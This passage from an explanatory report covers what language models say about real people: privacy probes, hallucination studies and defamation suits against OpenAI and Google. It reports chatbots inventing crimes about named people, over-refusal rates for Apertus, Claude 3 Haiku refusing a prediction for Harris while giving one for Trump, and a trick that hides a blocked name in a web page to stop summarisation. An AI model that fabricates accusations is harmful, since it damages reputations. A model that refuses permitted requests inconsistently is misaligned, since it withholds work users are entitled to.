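| Place of education | 10 | 60% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Employer | 7 | 14% |
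| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

The 11 features are less alarming than their number suggests. One is the number of people the participant had killed, which only eight people tested and for which zero is a safe guess. Another, awards received, is based on only three people. Most of the rest are suggested by a person's name or have only a few possible answers. Participants who thought their name revealed their background reported 50% accuracy, compared with 28% for those who did not.

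The researchers doubt that guessing explains all of the results, because GPT-4o did well even on less common traits, such as blue eyes. But the probe includes the first two letters of the participant's true answer, so a model can complete "Bl" as "blue" in a sentence about eye colour without having learned anything about the person. The comparison with an anonymous person should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. Accuracy was 61% for features that participants had seen or put online, and 32% for other features. This is stronger evidence that GPT-4o had learned about some participants, although people may be more likely to post facts that are easy to guess.

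GPT-4o did badly on facts that would help someone find or embarrass a private person. It got one of seven employers right, and no phone numbers or medical conditions. This is fairly reassuring about what the model learned in training, though the numbers are small. The Grok test shows that the reassurance doesn't extend to chatbots that can search the web.

Most participants (72%) said they would want models to erase or correct personal data about them, yet they considered only 4% of the models' answers a violation of privacy. The two results are compatible because most people had tested harmless features. In an earlier survey of 155 EU residents, people worried most about a model producing their phone number, home or medical condition, but fewer than 3% of the later participants chose to test their phone number or a medical condition. The researchers asked only about the participants' own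 data, so the results do not show whether the same people would let a senator erase a voting record.

Participants were mostly young and male, and all came from an online platform for paid surveys. The probes were in English. The researchers queried the models directly, without the extra safety features of products like ChatGPT, so an ordinary user might see less. But they supplied only a name, and a user who adds a town or a job may get more.

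### How fame affects invention

Models tend to invent more about obscure subjects, but they can also invent things about famous ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted one small model's answers by how many people visited the subject's Wikipedia page. For the least visited subjects, 5% of the answers were correct and 94% were errors that had little connection to what the model had learned about the subject. For the most visited, 52% were correct and 34% were such errors.

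The remaining 14% for popular subjects were errors that drew on real associations, compared with 1% for obscure ones. These errors may be harder to spot. ChatGPT's false claim about Mark Lemley and trade secrets looks like an example. The model in the study, LLaMA-3-8B, is old and small, and the subjects were not all people, so the percentages do not apply to current chatbots. But private and public people may need different checks. A model should check whether it has any information about a private person, and whether it has mistaken a topic connected with a public person for something that person did.

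Work on academics also suggests that a model's accuracy depends partly on how well documented the subject is. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested whether models could name a paper's authors and found that hallucination rates correlated with the paper's citation count.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether models credit famous people with things that obscure people did. It used questions that required a choice between two scientists, and measured fame by the length of each scientist's Wikipedia page, the number of visits and the number of external links. The models hallucinated less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Even when a model's separate answers about the two scientists did not settle the choice, it did not consistently pick the more famous one. These results leave open whether models confuse two obscure people who share a name,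 as ChatGPT did with the two Matt Novaks.

### Tests of damaging claims

In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) tested Apertus 1.5 in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian in Cyrillic script. The model reliably rejected a false claim about a lawsuit against a private person in every language except Serbian. It also did not consistently warn Serbian users about harmful health advice, so the weakness seems to be in the language generally and not in how the model treats people. The cause makes little difference to a falsely accused person, since a model that denies the accusation in French may still repeat it in Serbian.

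The biographies are harder to interpret. The danger is a text accurate enough to identify a private person but wrong about their life. Apertus usually avoided this by refusing, but it refused many other requests too. On a set of difficult prompts that look risky but are mostly harmless, the smaller version refused 81.5% and the larger one 67.6%. Xu and colleagues caution that some of those prompts deserved a refusal. Even so, a model this reluctant may decline to describe a private person without having recognised that the person is private. The developers did not report a matching test with public figures, which would have shown whether Apertus could distinguish them from private people. They also described the results of the defamation tests without giving counts.

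Suleymanov and colleagues found large differences among models before adding any protection. On questions designed to draw out sensitive, damaging or dangerous statements, GPT-5 produced such content in 48% of its answers, Grok-4.1-Fast in 94% and the small model Gemma-3-4B in 98%. Llama Guard 4, a separate program that screens answers for harmful content, detected almost none of it. Letting models reason for longer at first led them to draw more sensitive inferences, but it also helped them rewrite their answers safely.

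GPT-5's answers became slightly longer after editing because it added corrections and context, while smaller models tended to delete text or refuse. A model that can only cut might mention the organiser's arrests without saying that the charges were dropped, or leave out the arrests. However, the overall rates combine damage to reputations with unrelated problems, such as false claims about disinfectants, and do not distinguish public figures from private people.

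### Different answers about equally public people

During the 2024 US election, at least one model treated Kamala Harris and Donald Trump differently, although both belong to the same legal class. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used answers that researchers had collected almost daily from about a dozen models and configurations. One question asked the models to predict how voters would answer an exit poll on whether they had a favourable opinion of a candidate. Only the candidate's name differed between the Harris and Trump versions.

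Claude 3 Haiku made the prediction for Trump but refused to make it for Harris. Its stated reason was to avoid influencing political outcomes. Both were presidential candidates and major public figures, so how public they were cannot explain the difference. Parikh and colleagues suspect that companies had added safeguards against election misinformation, and that these could be sensitive to the candidate or to details of the prompt, but they did not have the evidence to say which.

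The models that answered also treated the two candidates differently. All nine overestimated Harris's favourability, by between 10% and 40%, while their errors for Trump were smaller and varied with the poll used for comparison. The study tested 2024 models on public opinion, not on either candidate's conduct, so it is weak evidence of how current models would discuss a senator's record. It is still a good reason to test rules about people in pairs, changing only the name, because a company that looked only at the Harris refusal might have taken it for a consistent policy on elections.

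### No direct test of the legal classes

No published study seems to have tested whether models can tell a limited-purpose public figure from a private person, or recognise an involuntary public figure. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) and other legal commentary discuss how defamation law should apply to a chatbot's false statements, which concerns the company's liability rather than the model's judgment.

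The closest test is *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), which had models decide whether online posts broke German criminal laws on insult and defamation. One prompt told the model to look for a disparaging value judgment about a living person or a specific group. Under that prompt, an abusive insult was enough to make a post criminal, but abusive criticism was criminal only if the topic was not of public interest. This rule depends on the topic rather than on who the target is, so it is nearer to *Rosenbloom* than to *Gertz*. The models also judged what other people had written, whereas a chatbot has to decide what to write itself.

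The other studies support only limited conclusions about the people in between. The famous people in the LMP2 audit all had extensive Wikipedia coverage, and the EU residents were ordinary members of the public. A model could handle both groups well and still fail with the organiser. She may be too obscure for the model to know much about her, which would make it more likely to invent something, yet her arrests are a legitimate subject. None of the studies included both a question relevant to a controversy and an unrelated question about the same person, so they cannot show whether a model would discuss the arrests and leave out the divorce.

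The best evidence about involuntary public figures is indirect. If how well models recognise a person depends on how much attention that person received at its peak, models may know quite a lot about someone like Richard Jewell. The same would be true of someone a false rumour had made briefly notorious.

A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could write news reports about an invented campaigner, give them to a model and ask about both her arrests and her divorce. They could then rewrite the reports to make her only a bystander at the protests, or someone the press had pursued over a rumour, and ask the same questions. Because she does not exist, the model could not have learned about her in training. Changing only the dates would show whether the model treats her as more private after twelve years.

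## Lawsuits and complaints over what chatbots said about people

People have begun to sue over claims that chatbots made up, like the ones researchers measure. The two American cases with the most detailed rulings both involve political campaigners with large audiences. In one, the judge had to decide whether the made-up claim was related to the subject on which the plaintiff was a public figure.

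### Mark Walters and the invented embezzlement

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes and calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights". His friend Fred Riehl edits a gun-rights news site and was on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a campaign group, in 2023. On 3 May that year, the foundation sued Washington State's attorney general, and Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint.

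According to OpenAI's brief, Riehl first pasted in parts of the document and got an accurate summary. He then started a new chat and pasted only a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents on the internet, but later in the same conversation it described a lawsuit. In ChatGPT's account, the foundation's founder, Alan Gottlieb, was suing Walters, accusing him of embezzling money as the foundation's treasurer and falsifying the accounts to hide it. ChatGPT also supplied the purported full text of the complaint.

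There was no such lawsuit, and Walters had never been the treasurer. Riehl checked with Gottlieb and knew within 90 minutes that the story was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* by the law professor Goldman. Walters sued OpenAI the following month. Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, let the case go ahead in January 2024 with little explanation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. On 19 May 2025, after the two sides exchanged evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone counts three independent grounds for her ruling.

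Cason first held that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it to state "actual facts" about Walters. Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce fiction before, OpenAI had repeatedly warned him about errors, and the version he was using was trained on text that predated the lawsuit. Cason also found that Riehl had not believed the story.

Walters read the evidence differently. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), his lawyer quoted Riehl's testimony that the answers were "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting" his friend. The lawyer compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins by saying that the story may not be true. He added that Georgia courts do not let a writer escape liability by labelling a story as fiction if readers could reasonably take it as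 fact.

This part of the ruling depends heavily on who was asking. Riehl had the real complaint and sat on the board of the organisation that filed it. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant sees the same warnings but has nothing to compare the answer with. Goldman points out that if general warnings are enough to defeat a claim, there is no point in bringing such lawsuits.

Cason's second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent things. She replied that this standard would make a developer liable however careful it had been, and that nobody could operate a language model under it. Walters had offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to prevent errors "industry-leading". Goldman notes that measuring OpenAI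 against its industry is convenient for OpenAI, because it largely sets the industry's standards.

The third ground was damages. Walters had conceded in his deposition that the answer did him no harm. He could not receive punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction, which Georgia law requires first. He argued that asking would have been futile, since Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could hardly correct a finished chat.

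The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defended the decision as sound policy because it encourages companies to warn users and work on reducing errors (AEI, 2025). It gave the example of a journalist who copies a chatbot's libel into a newspaper article. The victim would have a poor chance of winning a suit against the chatbot's developer but a better one against the newspaper. This division of responsibility is reasonable when a professional passes the chatbot's output on to the public. But most people who ask about a neighbour or a former colleague won't publish the answer, so the victim would have only the developer to sue.

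### Whether embezzlement is germane to gun rights

Walters would have lost even as a private figure, because Cason found no negligence. She still held that he was a public figure, citing his prominence on the radio and an audience he put at 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment. According to Goldman, she classed him as a limited-purpose public figure on the alleged embezzlement. OpenAI had also argued that he was a public figure on all subjects within the gun-rights community, and its law firm, Gibson Dunn, says she adopted all of its arguments.

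Walters accepted that he had thrust himself into gun-rights advocacy but denied that the false story had anything to do with it. In his brief, he compared the story to the collapse of the energy trader Enron, which caused a public controversy about corporate fraud, not energy. If the foundation's headquarters burned down, he added, news of the fire would not be about gun rights. Nobody had been debating embezzlement at the foundation before ChatGPT made up the allegation. He argued that OpenAI was therefore relying on a controversy it had created itself, which is forbidden under *Hutchinson* and later Georgia cases.

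OpenAI defined the controversy as the continuing advocacy by gun-rights organisations, in which Walters had plainly taken part. It then quoted the Georgia court's broad standard in the Jewell case: "Anything which might touch on the controversy is relevant." A claim that an advocate stole from an advocacy group would affect how much people trusted him on the group's cause.

OpenAI has the better argument under *Waldbaum*, where the cooperative's losses were germane whether or not anyone had been debating them. If a controversy had to be about the accusation itself, the actual malice rule would almost never protect a publisher that made a new mistake about a campaigner. *Hutchinson* also does not fit well, because OpenAI invented the accusation but did not create Walters's prominence.

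But OpenAI's approach puts very few limits on what is germane. Dishonesty of any kind might affect whether people listen to an advocate, so a false report that Walters had cheated on his taxes could be germane too. A court that followed Judge Russell's narrower approach in the Colker case might want evidence that the finances of gun-rights groups were already in dispute. OpenAI offered little beyond Riehl's remark that he had long reported on corruption in those groups.

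A generous test of germaneness also suits AI companies particularly well, because the stories models invent about people are likely to draw on what those people are known for, as ChatGPT's false claim about Mark Lemley and trade secrets did. A false story about a gun-rights commentator is likely to involve gun rights, and one about the pipeline organiser might say she stole donations to the campaign. If that connection is enough to make a story germane, campaigners will usually have to prove actual malice for the falsehoods that models are most likely to produce about them.

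### Robby Starbuck's suit against Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has run social media campaigns against diversity programmes at companies such as Walmart and Harley-Davidson, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In 2025 he sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. That case settled. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware.

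The suit covers 22 answers that Google's AI products gave between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included claims that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he had joined the Capitol riot, and that he had pleaded guilty to a crime after shooting a man in the leg. He says all of this was invented, along with the sources the products cited. Google has not argued that any of the claims are true.

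Unlike Walters, Starbuck had complained beforehand. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, had linked him to a white supremacist, and a Google employee contacted him. Two months later she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His lawsuit also describes two letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, shortly before the first of the 22 answers.

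On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and decide only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, not whether he probably would. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer call Delaware's rules unusually permissive. They also explain that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover text that an AI system generates itself.

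Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the answers. Adams pointed to two people who had asked Starbuck about them, and to his allegation, based on a figure from Google's own chatbot, that 2,843,917 users had received false statements. Google objected that Starbuck could not accuse the chatbot of constant falsehood and also rely on its output. Adams replied that to reject the figure she would have to assume the chatbot's output was always false, and that she could not make such an assumption in Google's favour.

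Adams gave *Walters* little weight because Cason had ruled after seeing the evidence. Delaware law does not require proof that the reader believed a defamatory statement. Adams also could not tell which warnings Google had shown to which users, because the complaint did not mention the warnings and Google had not supplied them in a form she could rely on.

Both sides agreed, for this motion only, that Starbuck was a public figure, so he had to allege actual malice. His boldest evidence was another answer, in which the chatbot supposedly admitted a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams accepted that an AI system might be able to examine its own programming and accurately report what it found. "Sensational as that theory may be," she wrote, she would not disregard it before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

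Calvert (2026) singles out the same "sensational" theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, and asks in the subtitle what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". The theory may help Starbuck get access to Google's records, but what the chatbot said is weak evidence of what Google intended. A model writes about its own design the same way it writes about Starbuck, by producing a plausible answer. It ordinarily has no access to its developers' motives or to a count of other people's conversations, and a user who suspects bias can easily prompt it to produce a confession.

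Volokh (2025) had already dismissed these supposed admissions as "red herrings" in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*. Google's emails, training instructions and logs would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them. No later ruling in the case seems to have been published.

### Whose knowledge counts

Actual malice depends on what a speaker knew or suspected, and nobody at an AI company reads most answers before users do. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court looked at what the people responsible for publishing the advertisement knew. OpenAI relied on that in *Walters*, arguing that no employee had written or reviewed the answer, or even knew about it before Walters sued. OpenAI added in a footnote that it was "highly unlikely" he could ever prove actual malice over a computer's output.

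Walters objected that this would let a company release a machine that defames people and escape liability because no human was involved. He proposed that OpenAI met the standard for actual malice because it knew that ChatGPT invented things and kept it running. But a newspaper also knows that some of its stories will contain errors. If that were actual malice, every publisher would be guilty of it, and the rule would no longer protect honest mistakes. Cason found that OpenAI's work to reduce errors and its warnings to users were evidence against actual malice.

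Notice of a particular error is a more promising basis for liability. Suppose Starbuck writes to Google that he was not at the Capitol riot, and someone at Google confirms that no source places him there. If the chatbot keeps repeating that he was and Google does nothing, the company is in much the same position as a publisher who reprints a story after learning that it is false. Volokh thinks such facts might be enough, and stresses that the relevant knowledge is that of "Google the company", not the AI.

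Adams let Starbuck pursue this argument without deciding whether it would succeed. She had not seen his two letters and did not know which claims he had denied in them. This could matter a good deal, because the chatbot's answers kept changing. Google would know from a letter about the riot that later answers about the riot were false, but not that its chatbot would invent a shooting in October. Starbuck might reply that anyone who had seen so many fabrications about one man should expect more. Courts would then have to decide how specific a warning must be before ignoring it is reckless.

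He must also show that the people responsible for the answers knew. Google argued that telling its lawyers was not enough. Adams was not convinced, partly because AI products are run by teams that might include lawyers. If notice to the legal department never counted, a company could avoid knowledge by keeping complaints away from its engineers.

A denial does not prove that an accusation is false, but a company can check a hallucination more easily than a newspaper can check a disputed story from an anonymous witness. If a chatbot cites a nonexistent article about a conviction, an employee could find that out in minutes. Correcting the model may take much longer. Google complained that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams knew of no binding rule that required Starbuck to do so. A company that tried hard to stop the answers and failed would have a much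 better defence than one that ignored him.

The argument from notice works best for people who find out what chatbots say about them. Starbuck has a large following, and strangers asked him about what they had read. But a private person may never learn that a landlord turned down their application because of something a chatbot said.

### Plaintiffs with little or no public profile

Private plaintiffs in the United States have less to prove about fault, and they may also find it easier than a famous campaigner to show what a false answer cost them. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results, said the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading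 the claim, and it is seeking at least $110 million. Google moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court.

Selling solar panels does not make a contractor a public figure, and under *Hutchinson* Google could not make Wolf River one by inventing a lawsuit. Wolf River also has the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. To prove negligence, it would still have to show what Google should have done differently, which Walters failed to show in his own case. Checking whether the linked pages mention the company in connection with the attorney general's case seems a fairly modest precaution.

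Jeffery Battle, a US Air Force veteran who runs an aerospace education business, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who was convicted of levying war against the United States. Each part of the summary was roughly true of one of the two men, so checking only whether a source supported each sentence could have missed the error. A model also has to establish that its sources are about the same person. In October 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms of use, which makes a public ruling on Battle's claim unlikely.

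Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT about himself in 2024. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. A neighbour who recognised him from these details would be more likely to believe the story.

The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data-protection authority in March 2025. noyb relied on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, which applies whether or not the person is a public figure. It also argued that warning users about mistakes does not excuse a company from that requirement, whereas Cason treated such warnings as a reason to rule for OpenAI. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb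 feared that the false information remained inside the model. None of these three disputes seems to have led to a published decision on whether the statements were unlawful.

### The German ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews. Two publishing companies in Munich complained that the summaries linked them to dishonest business practices. Moody (2026) reports in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* that the system had confused them with other companies and made connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. The publishers had formally demanded that Google stop, but did not get a satisfactory response.

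On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for a falsehood in its summaries (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content rather than search results, so Google could not use the protections that European law gives to search engines and hosts of other people's material. Vetrugno (2026) observes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary.

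PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons. AI Overviews use their own words, and they can contain claims that no source made. If the law treated them like a list of links, people harmed by an invented claim would have no remedy, because there would be no original publisher to sue. The last reason applies to most of the cases above, including those of Walters and Holmen.

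German law allows an order to stop a false statement without proof of fault, so the court did not need to consider what anyone at Google knew. Whether the plaintiff is a public figure therefore matters far less than in an American suit for damages. A senator and a private person could both ask a court to stop an invented criminal record from appearing. The publishers received an interim order, backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation, but the court refused part of their request. Other German courts need not follow the decision, because it comes from a court of first instance.

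A newspaper can comply with an order like this by deleting a sentence from its website, but a chatbot may produce the same claim again in different words. The surest way for the chatbot's developer to comply is to stop it from discussing the person or company at all.

### Blocked names

OpenAI has blocked ChatGPT from writing certain names. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names that did the same, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, the law professor who had commented on the Spears case. ChatGPT had falsely described Hood as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose, and had invented a harassment allegation against Turley. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and unblocked the name within days.

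The name alone triggers this kind of block, whoever the person is, whether or not they are a public figure, and whatever the user asked. It stops false claims about Hood's past, but also answers about how Hood voted as mayor. It affects everyone with the same name, so a teacher called Jonathan Turley could not get help with a covering letter. Someone could also stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page by hiding a blocked name in it.

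Blocking names was the wrong remedy for most of the people OpenAI used it for. Public figures are more likely to discover a false answer and to have the means to complain, but they are also the people users most often have good reason to ask about. Blocking Holmen's name would have spared him a horrifying accusation and deprived the public of almost nothing. For a mayor or an activist like Starbuck, a company could instead recheck only the answers that allege misconduct, as Volokh suggested.
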